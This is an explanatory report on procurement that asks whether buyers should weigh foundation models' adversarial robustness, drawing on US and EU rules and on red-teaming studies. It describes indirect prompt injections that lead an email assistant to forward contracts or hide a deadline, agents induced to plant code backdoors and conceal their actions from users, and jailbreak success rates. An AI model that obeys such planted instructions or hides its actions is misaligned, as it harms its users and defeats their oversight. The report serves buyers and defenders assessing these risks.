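# Should organisations choose foundation models partly on evidence of adversarial robustness?

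## Robustness tests and where they enter a purchase

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many different products. Companies and governments buy these models to answer customers, search records and write software. They also use them to run agents, which are systems that read material, decide on a next step and carry it out, for instance by sending an email or changing a file. Buyers can compare models on capability, price and adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Robustness differs from ordinary reliability because a model that rarely errs on honest requests may still be misled by someone who has worked out how, and an attacker will keep repeating whatever works.

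Developers, academics and government laboratories publish robustness tests. Buyers and security specialists disagree about whether the results should influence the choice of a model. The answer depends partly on what the organisation is buying and who might attack it.

### What the organisation buys

Some developers release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Buyers therefore have three options. They can buy a finished product, such as Microsoft Copilot, with the model already inside. They can use a hosted service, such as Amazon Bedrock, to connect their own software to a model on the provider's machines. Or they can download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

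The table below follows the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS. Microsoft divides responsibility between itself and its cloud customers in a similar way.

| Purchase | What the buyer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Settings, the data the product may reach, rules for staff | The model, the application and most safeguards |
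| Hosted service | Which model to use, the application around it, its data connections and safeguards | The model, the machines that run it, basic filters |
| Downloaded weights | The running model, every safeguard around it, any changes to the weights | How the developer trained the model before release |

Buyers of a finished product often cannot choose the model inside it, and CoSAI lists dependence on the provider's safety systems among the risks of buying this way. Customers of a hosted service are responsible for evaluating models and selecting a vendor, so a comparison of robustness is most directly useful to them.

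Running downloaded weights gives the buyer the most control and the most work. The buyer has to supply its own system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights, such as a filter on the model's inputs or outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users of open-weight models can also remove the safety controls and run the models without a commercial provider. Finished products require the least expertise, and Microsoft, which sells them, advises organisations to start there.

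In one of CoSAI's examples, an attacker gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from those records. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach and for having a plan for when things go wrong. An organisation that builds on a hosted model often fills both of the last two roles. The model's weakness is one fault among several, but it is the one the buyer cannot repair and can only work around or avoid by choosing another model.

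### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to do what its provider forbids, such as helping with a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user. NIST distinguishes the two by who attacks, and the main user is often the one harmed by an indirect injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls an indirect injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent. People constantly confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. Jailbreak tests don't measure whether a model resists instructions hidden in an email, so a buyer can't take a good jailbreak score as evidence of that protection.

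Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one run of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between an instruction and a document. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

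Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises their email and can send replies. Anyone can put text in front of this assistant by emailing an employee. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's contracts to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant follows the instruction and sends the contracts. The employee has done nothing wrong and may see only an ordinary summary.

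Willison (2026) described how one hostile message led Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to send out content from a user's mail when the user had only asked for a summary. Attacks can also hide information from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which the attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the date.

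In a jailbreak at the same firm, by contrast, an employee talks the assistant into explaining something the provider forbids. The firm would rather this did not happen, but it knows who the employee is, can keep logs, and can discipline people. The employee could also have tried the same trick at home on a consumer chatbot. Most of the possible harm falls on people outside the firm, so the provider cares a great deal about jailbreaks, but this buyer may hardly care. When choosing between two models for the assistant, the firm could reasonably study the injection results and skim the jailbreak results.

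The priorities can reverse for a chatbot on a public website. Its users are strangers, and if it reads only what they type, a third party has nowhere to hide an instruction. CoSAI describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. This was not strictly a jailbreak, because the rule the chatbot broke was the dealer's own. But the attacker was the user, so a dealer would want to know how well a model follows its instructions when a customer tries to get around them.

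In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI notes that whoever hosts such a model can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. A determined misuser can therefore download a copy and remove the safeguards, whatever any one buyer decides. But the sender of a hostile email cannot alter the buyer's copy, so any resistance to prompt injection that the developer trained into the weights still works for the buyer, unless the buyer removes it.

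### What a test measures

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a single case in an injection test. The tester gives an agent a legitimate task and plants an instruction to do something harmful in material the agent will encounter. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. A jailbreak test is simpler. The tester disguises a request for something forbidden and checks whether the model provides it.

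Testers usually report an attack success rate, which they can calculate by attack or by goal. Suppose a tester sends the email assistant ten hostile messages, once each, and the assistant obeys three. The success rate by attack is 30%. But the ten messages may serve only four goals: five try to get contracts forwarded, two to delete a message, two to send a fraudulent link to colleagues, and one to hide a deadline. If two of the successes forwarded contracts and the other deleted a message, the attacker reached two of the four goals, so the success rate by goal is 50%. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the rate by attack, dividing successes by total attempts. To interpret a vendor's percentage, a reader has to know which method the vendor used.

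The attack success rate also depends on two other choices. The first is who or what judges whether each attack worked, which may be a person, a fixed rule (such as whether the contracts were sent), or another AI model that reads the record. The second is the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have, how much effort they can make, and what they want. For the email assistant, a sensible threat model might be a stranger who wants confidential files and can send any number of messages but cannot see the assistant's replies. Letting the attacker watch the assistant work makes the test harder, so a higher success rate on that test does not necessarily mean the model is weaker.

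Even a carefully counted success rate does not show who is harmed. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated online store and sorted the attacks by whether the victim was the shopper, the sellers or the platform. They ran two agent systems, each with two models, through 3,168 attacked runs. Overall, indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the set-up. Attacks aimed at sellers were the most likely to work. Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time and mostly left the shopping task intact, so a shopper who checked only that the order had gone through would have noticed nothing. A company whose staff buy supplies through such an agent and a company that runs the marketplace should look at different parts of these results rather than rely on the overall rate.

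### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed evidence often comes from the seller. Developers report their own tests of a model in a system card, including the results of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. CoSAI's list of the minimum that a customer should require from a model provider includes red team results and the model card, which is similar to a system card but usually shorter. The developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also chooses the attacks and decides what to publish.

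A fixed benchmark tests every model against the same attacks. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates agents working in an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. Benchmarks like this are cheap to repeat and treat all models alike, but they become outdated because developers learn to block known attacks while real attackers move on to new ones. Security researchers therefore put more trust in adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the target behaves.

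Public attack competitions produce many adaptive attacks by offering prizes to anyone who can break a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran against 13 models.

Government assessments come from independent evaluators, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which are neither the model's developer nor its buyer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models did, but appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The firm with the email assistant would care about the hijacking result and might ignore the biology result.

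The buyer's own tests come closest to its real situation and take the most effort. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for federal agencies, has enlisted CAISI and expects its help in choosing and interpreting benchmarks and in testing models inside real federal workflows. GSA says its USAi platform also lets government staff try models before they make procurement decisions.

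NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find, and that each one measures a model at one point in time.

### Four points of entry

Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, written for the UK public sector, divides a purchase into planning, publication of the specification, selection and award, and contract management. Private companies follow much the same steps with less paperwork. Buyers can use evidence about robustness at four points in this process.

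Evidence of adversarial robustness can enter the specification as a minimum requirement. The buyer might reject any bid that lacks prompt-injection test results for agents, or any model on which attacks succeed more often than a stated rate in a named test. The buyer then excludes bids that fail, whatever their quality or price. Such a threshold needs a test that every bidder can take on equal terms.

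At the selection stage, buyers can score robustness as one criterion among several, so a bidder can offset weak robustness with other strengths. For example, one bid might score 90 out of 100 for capability and cost combined and 40 for robustness, while its rival scores 80 and 90. If robustness carries a tenth of the total weight, the first bid wins by 85 to 81. If it carries a fifth, the second wins by 82 to 80. The order changes at a weight of one sixth, so a buyer who scores robustness has to decide carefully how much it matters.

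Contract terms can cover changes after the purchase. The provider of a hosted model can replace it or alter its safeguards without telling customers (a silent update), so the test results used to choose the model may no longer describe the one in use. The buyer can ask for a pinned version (a dated version that the provider undertakes not to replace under the same name), or for notice and fresh test results with every change. The contract can also settle who pays after a successful attack. CoSAI says its framework assigns accountability but leaves consequences to law and contracts.

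Finally, the buyer can test the model after awarding the contract. UK government guidelines provide for ongoing model testing during a contract, according to Local Government Lawyer. Buyers have a reason to keep testing even if the model stays the same, because new attacks emerge.

How an organisation obtains a model limits which of these options it has. A customer buying a finished product can seldom choose the model, so it has to rely on the contract and on requirements for the whole product. An organisation that downloads free weights may have no vendor to sign a contract with, in which case it has to compare published results before downloading and run its own tests afterwards.

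Views differ on how much evidence of robustness should weigh against capability and price. Some hold that it should count in the choice of model, because models differ sharply in how often attacks on them succeed. CAISI supports this view, suggesting that comparative security tests can inform users about the models they might adopt. Others would rely on the system around the model for protection, because they expect every model to give way sometimes. David C argues that designers should limit what a confused model is able to do, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A third group puts capability and cost first, since a model that does the job badly or too expensively causes problems every day, while an attack may never come. They could add that a success rate from someone else's test is a weak reason to pay more or accept a less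 capable model.

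## What buyers and procurement rules ask for today

US federal agencies must test AI products before buying them, as far as practicable, and must keep the right to test them afterwards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, set these duties in April 2025 but did not require the tests to include attacks. OMB's second memorandum, from December 2025, mentions red teaming as a check for political and other bias. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since added a standard contract clause for AI, in force from 19 October 2026, that lets the government run its own tests on products it has bought. An agency that cares about adversarial robustness can use all four provisions to address it, but it has to do so on its own initiative because OMB and GSA wrote mainly about performance, bias and data protection.

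### Testing before and after the award

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually cited as M-25-22, applies to purchases that agencies opened to bidders from the end of September 2025. It doesn't apply to national security systems, or to common commercial products with some AI inside, such as an email program that corrects spelling. To decide whether a product counts as common, agencies look at whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The memorandum would probably apply to an assistant that an agency buys to have AI read and answer its email.

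OMB wants agencies to seek demonstrations and tests while they are still researching the market, in conditions close to those in which they will use the product, including on the agency's own networks. Once bids arrive, agencies must test what the bidders propose "to the greatest extent practicable", so that they understand its capabilities and limitations. Obeying hidden instructions in an email is certainly a limitation, so an agency has good grounds to plant some and compare how the bidders' products respond. But an agency could also do what OMB asks by testing the products only on ordinary tasks, without any attacks.

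The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the access and time this takes. Agencies must choose their own test data. The vendor should not be able to see this data, and it should be as close as possible to the data in actual use.

Withholding test data from the vendor works very well for attack tests, because developers learn to block the attacks they know. Making the data resemble real use is less helpful, because an agency's mailbox may contain no successful hostile messages, or none that anyone has noticed. A representative sample of last month's email would therefore reveal almost nothing about how well a model resists prompt injection. Testers have to add attacks deliberately, based on what a future attacker would send rather than on past email.

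Agencies may instead let the vendor do the testing, if they monitor it closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. The contract must describe the vendor's testing procedures. It must also let the agency share those procedures and the results internally, so a department could reuse a vendor's attack results from one purchase in its next.

OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. An agency could make a maximum attack success rate one of these standards. It would have to specify the test, the threat model and how to count successful attacks, or the vendor could meet the standard by choosing an easier test.

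The words "red-teaming" appear in M-25-22 only in a footnote about its scope, which excludes work on general testing methods, including methods for red teaming, from the purchasing rules. Under a separate security requirement, an agency official must authorise any AI system that runs as a government information system before staff start using it. OMB places this authorisation under contract administration, after the award. If the official then finds that the assistant is easy to hijack, they can demand tighter limits on what it may do or refuse permission, but the agency has already chosen the model.

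### System cards and red teaming for bias

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, the language models that agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. OMB tells agencies how to write these two principles into contracts and what evidence to collect.

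Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what the developer forbids
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the two principles

The cards matter most for robustness. OMB says they often include identified risks, the steps taken to reduce those risks, and benchmark scores. If the developer reported its red teaming in the system card, the agency will receive those results. But OMB doesn't specify which tests a card must contain, so a bidder could meet the minimum with a long account of prompt-injection tests or with a few pages that include none.

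An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional list includes the types of output that the vendor's filters block and any controls a reseller has added to another company's model. Both would help a buyer understand the system-level safeguards. The list also includes red teaming, which OMB describes as a way "to protect against incidents of bias in generated output". A tester might pose as a partisan user and try to get a slanted answer. These methods overlap with jailbreaking, so a buyer would learn little about prompt injection from the results.

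OMB wants these extra requests to stay close to the two principles. M-25-22, which sets a broad duty to test for limitations and risks, therefore gives an agency a stronger basis for requesting prompt-injection results than the only OMB memorandum that includes questions for vendors about red teaming.

OMB's example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security team shows how differently the two memoranda approach a product. OMB comments that truthfulness will probably matter more for this tool than political neutrality, which is surely right. But much of the text the tool reads may be written by attackers, such as suspicious emails and records of what intruders typed. An agency could collect every document on OMB's list, confirm that the summaries are accurate on ordinary incidents, and still not know whether an intruder could plant a sentence that makes the tool leave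 an incident out.

A footnote in M-26-04 gives agencies a way to score robustness. They may use vendors' disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers if the solicitation included relevant evaluation factors. An agency that wanted robustness to count for a tenth or a fifth of the marks would have to say so when it invited bids. It could then use the system cards it must request anyway, but it would probably also want its own test results because the cards may vary a lot.

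M-26-04 also ties its penalties to the two principles. Agencies should make the documentation requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The closest thing to a minimum requirement is therefore that vendors hand over documents, with no threshold for what those documents reveal about attacks.

### The GSA clause from March to October

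GSA's clause matters beyond GSA because other agencies buy through its government-wide contracts. GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and released a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), for public comment on 17 June. It issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulation (GSA, 2026). Contracting officers may choose to add the new terms to existing contracts.

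The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) did not require contractors to carry out adversarial testing, but it gave the government a broad right to test. Agencies could run automated assessments at any time, with their own benchmarks, on the AI system "as deployed and configured for government users". They could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factors the government chose, and the contractor had to provide the tools to run the tests.

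The right remained after both revisions. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes nearly the same list from the final text, including the open-ended "other factors", which could include resistance to agent hijacking. The agency with the email assistant needs to test the product as deployed, because the result would then reflect the filters and the limits on sending mail as well as the model.

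Testing a hosted model in secret is difficult because every test message passes through the provider's machines. The provider could in principle collect the attacks and train the next version to resist exactly those. GSA's March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as Government Data, which contractors may not use to train or improve a model. An agency could then reuse its attacks on the next version with more confidence.

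The clause's wording, "automated assessments" with "benchmarks", most naturally describes a fixed list of cases that a program runs and scores. A program can also generate adaptive attacks, so the right plausibly extends to those. The wording less clearly covers a team of people who spend two weeks trying to break the assistant, and an agency that wants one would do well to say so in its order. The agency may also need permission for tests that the provider's ordinary terms of service forbid. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, which should help.

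The table compares the terms most relevant to robustness. The March terms come from GSA's draft. The June terms come from *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final terms come from Will, the Wiley alert and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
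|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems in general | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language-model products the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Right kept | Right kept; contractor makes best efforts to provide the means |
| Notice that a change has weakened guardrails | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it |
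| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | Reasonable effort: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | 30 days' notice, plus a minimum evaluation period | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor |
| Suppliers covered | Contractor answers for its service providers | Suppliers in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The seven-day notice is the term closest to a robustness requirement. Contractors must report a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", along with changes that increase bias or reduce performance or truthfulness. An update that made a model more willing to follow instructions hidden in a document would arguably have to be reported. The contractor must describe the change, how it evaluated it and any negative effects it found.

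But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so a vendor has to report a drop in robustness only if it finds one. A vendor that checks whether each update answers questions correctly, but doesn't repeat its attack tests, may never find the drop. Letson and colleagues advise contractors that they will need monitoring that can catch such changes. An agency could ask for this directly by requiring a named attack test after each update.

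The notice about weakened guardrails also depends on a change to the model, so it would not clearly cover cases where researchers discover a new way to hijack a model the vendor has not altered. Under the March draft, the government could request documents on a system's known limitations, but it would have had to know when to ask.

### When an attack counts as an incident

GSA's March draft dealt with successful attacks separately. It required the contractor to report any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it, give daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. GSA took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An assistant that forwarded an agency's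 contracts to a stranger would breach confidentiality, so the contractor would have to report it. PubK Group, a publisher on government contracting, says the June draft also requires notice of incidents within 72 hours.

In June, GSA proposed that contractors report any known failure by a supplier to follow the clause. The final text, according to the Wiley alert, sets a separate 72-hour deadline for contractors to report a material violation of the clause. A successful prompt injection would not always be a material violation, since it can happen even when the contractor has taken every precaution it promised.

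The incident may go unnoticed, since the employee may have seen only an ordinary summary. GSA's provisions on agents could help reveal it. As Zava describes the final text, the contractor must make available a summary of an agent's intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system performs and records them. An investigator reading this summary might see that the assistant opened a message from an unknown sender and then sent an attachment out of the agency. Zava recommends pulling one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing. It would be sensible to plant an attack first and check whether the summary shows it.

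GSA has also made it easier to suspend a model. The June draft allowed the government to suspend one until the contractor had dealt with its performance problems. The final text, according to Will, allows suspension "at any time". An agency whose assistant failed an attack test could switch it off the same day without first establishing that the contractor had broken a promise.

### A buyer that wants fewer refusals

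One term that GSA proposed in the March draft conflicted with one kind of robustness. It would have barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's or provider's own discretionary policies, although it would not have required anyone to retrain a model. Law firms disagreed about whether the June revision kept this term. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reported that the ban on refusals had been removed, while Letson and colleagues listed it among the provisions that were largely unchanged.

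In this proposal, which did not last, the government was the user and asked to be exempt from some of the provider's prohibitions. A buyer in this position might even count some resistance to jailbreaks by its own staff as a defect. If an agency's specification used a single "robustness" figure that combined jailbreaks and prompt injections, the agency could end up rewarding the refusals it was trying to negotiate away.

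### Who can answer for the model

Contractors' main complaint about the June draft was that it made them answerable for models they did not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, raised this in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that most contractors integrate or use a language model that another company develops and runs, so they may lack the technical access or bargaining power to make that company comply, and they cannot certify facts that it will not share. "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control," the Coalition wrote. It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a model provider refuses to cooperate, and to require only commercially reasonable efforts to get information from the provider.

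These comments were about data handling, bias monitoring and disclosure, but the argument also applies to attack tests. A reseller can pass on the developer's system card, but it usually can't say how many attempts the red team made or which attacks the developer left out of the card. OMB accounts for this in M-26-04, which tells agencies to expect more information from vendors close to the original developer and less from others. If an agency required detailed robustness results from every bidder, it might favour developers who sell directly over resellers offering the same model.

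Other companies disagreed about where the responsibility should go instead. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports on more than 75 comments. Palantir, which provides a platform on which customers run other companies' models, thought it irrational to hold a platform provider accountable for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to the duties GSA's draft would have imposed on publishers of open models who never see government data and have no contract with the government. It argued that these publishers could not fulfil the duties, so the rule would shut their models out of federal contracts. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) also called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable.

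GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle that obligations should follow the data. Under the final text, the clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and the main contractor must use best efforts to vet them. This rule is reasonable for protecting data, but it leaves a gap for robustness, because the company that trained a model is best able to explain and fix its weaknesses. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer handles no government data and has no obligations to the agency under the clause, so the contractor would have to discover any weakness itself or read about it.

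Civil liberties groups worried instead about what the government would test for. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports evaluating models for bias but doubts that anyone knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She wants requirements that contractors and a reasonably educated public can understand. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the "unbiased AI principles" technically and contractually unworkable, and GSA removed the term from most of the final clause.

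A requirement for attack testing would be easier to make precise than one for ideological neutrality, because testers can clearly establish whether an assistant forwarded a planted file to a test address. The requirement would still need careful drafting. "The model must be robust against prompt injection" is about as vague as "the model must be neutral", because every model can be fooled by someone, and a contractor could not tell in advance whether its model complied.

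### Excluding models by origin

The US government has been more willing to set minimum requirements for a model's origin than for its resistance to attack. GSA's March draft would have banned foreign AI systems and any components that non-US entities had developed or controlled. An agency could not have used a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, even if it had performed best in every hijacking test.

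GSA softened its foreign-control requirements in June. Letson and colleagues describe criteria that favoured models from US companies under US jurisdiction, barred core components controlled by adversary governments, and allowed incidental foreign parts if they posed no security risk. In the final text, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, code and data. Will reports that models with public weights but private training data don't get this exception.

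Origin and robustness are separate concerns, and an agency can have good reason to exclude a model for its origin even if the model resists attack. A foreign government might compel a provider to hand over data, which no attack test would detect. Developers might also have planted a hidden behaviour in training, which outsiders have a better chance of finding if they can access the code and data. But American models can be easy to hijack too, so an agency that has excluded suppliers by origin still needs other evidence to choose among the rest, such as whether their models would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

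### What European buyers can obtain

The EU's AI Act requires some developers, rather than buyers, to carry out adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines as large-scale harm, for instance to public health or safety. Testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon fits that purpose more obviously than testing whether it will leak one company's contracts.

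Buyers don't automatically see the results of adversarial testing. Developers describe the testing in a technical file that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a different set of documents, which covers topics including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it and the data used to develop it. A European company choosing a model for its email assistant can be fairly sure that the developer of a leading model has tested it with attacks. To learn how often the attacks worked, and whether any of them resembled a hostile email, the company has to rely on what the developer publishes or negotiate for more.

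### Borrowing the terms for a private contract

Private companies can ask for the same terms as the US government, though few have its bargaining power. Zava, who writes on managing AI for businesses, suggests borrowing the structure of GSA's clause when renewing a contract. Zava advises asking for access to the replacement while the old model still runs, and finding out exactly when the evaluation period begins. Zava also warns that a contractor reselling another company's model can promise less than it seems to. If the original provider retires the model, the contractor need only notify the customer within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

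Zava would then run both models through the same cases and compare acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. These measure capability and cost. One adviser's list is weak evidence of how companies in general choose, but the list is a natural one because every item affects the business from the first day. A company that already has such a set of cases could add a few dozen with hostile instructions planted in the documents, and count how often each model follows those instructions. Devising the attacks takes some skill, and the company may have to hire someone who has it. It would already have the access, the evaluation period and the staff to read the results.

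## The case for making robustness a selection criterion

People who favour robustness as a selection criterion make four claims. Models differ widely in how well they resist the same attacks, and a model's robustness cannot be judged from its capability. Customers of a hosted model cannot repair a weakness, because only the provider can retrain the model. Vendors also work on whatever their customers compare, so buyers who ask about robustness give them a reason to improve it.

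CAISI supported comparative security tests as a way to help users choose a model, based on a public attack competition in which leading models "differed sharply". It did not say how much weight buyers should give the tests. CAISI had also helped analyse the competition, so it was partly endorsing its own work.

### One weakness in many products

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, go further and call the difference between two models "a supply-chain risk determination, not a product preference", because, they argue, a model's behaviour under attack carries over into every system that embeds it. If the firm with the email assistant later used the same model to search its contracts and answer customers, it would have the same weakness in three places.

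In one jailbreak experiment, five copies of a small open-weight model made 225 attacks on GPT-4o and 225 on Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy used a different strategy, and the copies shared what worked. The requests were for explosives instructions, a phishing email and help with hacking. AI judges counted 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o as successes, against 40.0% for Claude. One of the researchers then read every response the judges had passed and kept only those with concrete, usable instructions for causing harm. This lowered the success rate to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much worse, although none put Claude at exactly zero.

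A buyer that ignored robustness would have missed a very large difference between these two models. But Riegler and colleagues point out that a buyer that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would also have missed it, because it would have excluded both. They want buyers to ask for figures based on actual harm, a breakdown of what the model and the surrounding software each contribute, and evaluation code that outsiders can audit. Newer models had replaced both targets by mid-2026. The attacks were all jailbreaks, so the firm with the email assistant could accept the supply-chain argument but would still need results from a prompt injection test.

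### How the Arena worked

The largest published comparison of models under prompt injection is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran it as a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded.

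The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task and left a gap for the participant to fill in something the agent would read, such as a product review or a message. The harmful action always resembled the agent's current work. For example, while an agent was fixing a bug, participants tried to make it insert a backdoor into the same code.

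Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Each saw the models under random names, listed alphabetically, so nobody could target a famous brand and the model selected by default was effectively random.

Two judges decided whether an attack had worked. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the exact harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it kept the attack hidden from the user, with a pass mark of 7. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges to succeed. If the email assistant forwarded the contracts but mentioned this in its summary, the attack would usually count as a failure.

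The success rates are by attack, and the attempts include the many that participants tried out and never submitted for judging.

### What the attackers achieved

Every model failed to resist at least some attacks. The table compares the most robust model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the least robust, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers 37 scenarios because the organisers left four pilot scenarios out of the results.

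| Result in the Arena | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all scenarios | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successful attempts, tool use | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Successful attempts, computer use | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance of breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 for Opus 4.5. Real attempts don't fit that assumption, because participants learned as they went and never broke Opus in 24 of the scenarios. But the calculation gives some idea of how much more work an attacker would have to do against the more robust model, and how many more hostile emails a firm would have a chance to notice.

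The other models fell between these two. Attackers also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it could be tested on, which excluded computer use because the model cannot process images. Across all models, attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Tool use is the most relevant category for the firm with the email assistant, and there Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the weakest model but much closer to the others than its overall rate suggests.

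The seventeenfold gap in the overall rates partly reflects how often each model concealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The published figures imply that Opus acted in about 2% of attempts and concealed the action in about a quarter of those. For a firm that cares about leaked contracts whether or not the assistant discloses the leak, the relevant gap is about eightfold, which is still large.

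### Capability as a guide

Buyers already collect evidence about capability, so they could skip robustness tests if more capable models were reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A correlation of −1 would mean that success rates fall in a perfectly straight line as scores rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), so chance alone could easily have produced it.

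Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, summarised this finding for Gray Swan as "Smarter ≠ safer". But 13 models are too few to rule out a real connection. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so capability might help quite a lot or hurt slightly.

But the link between capability and robustness is too weak for a buyer, who has to predict how one particular model will behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does.

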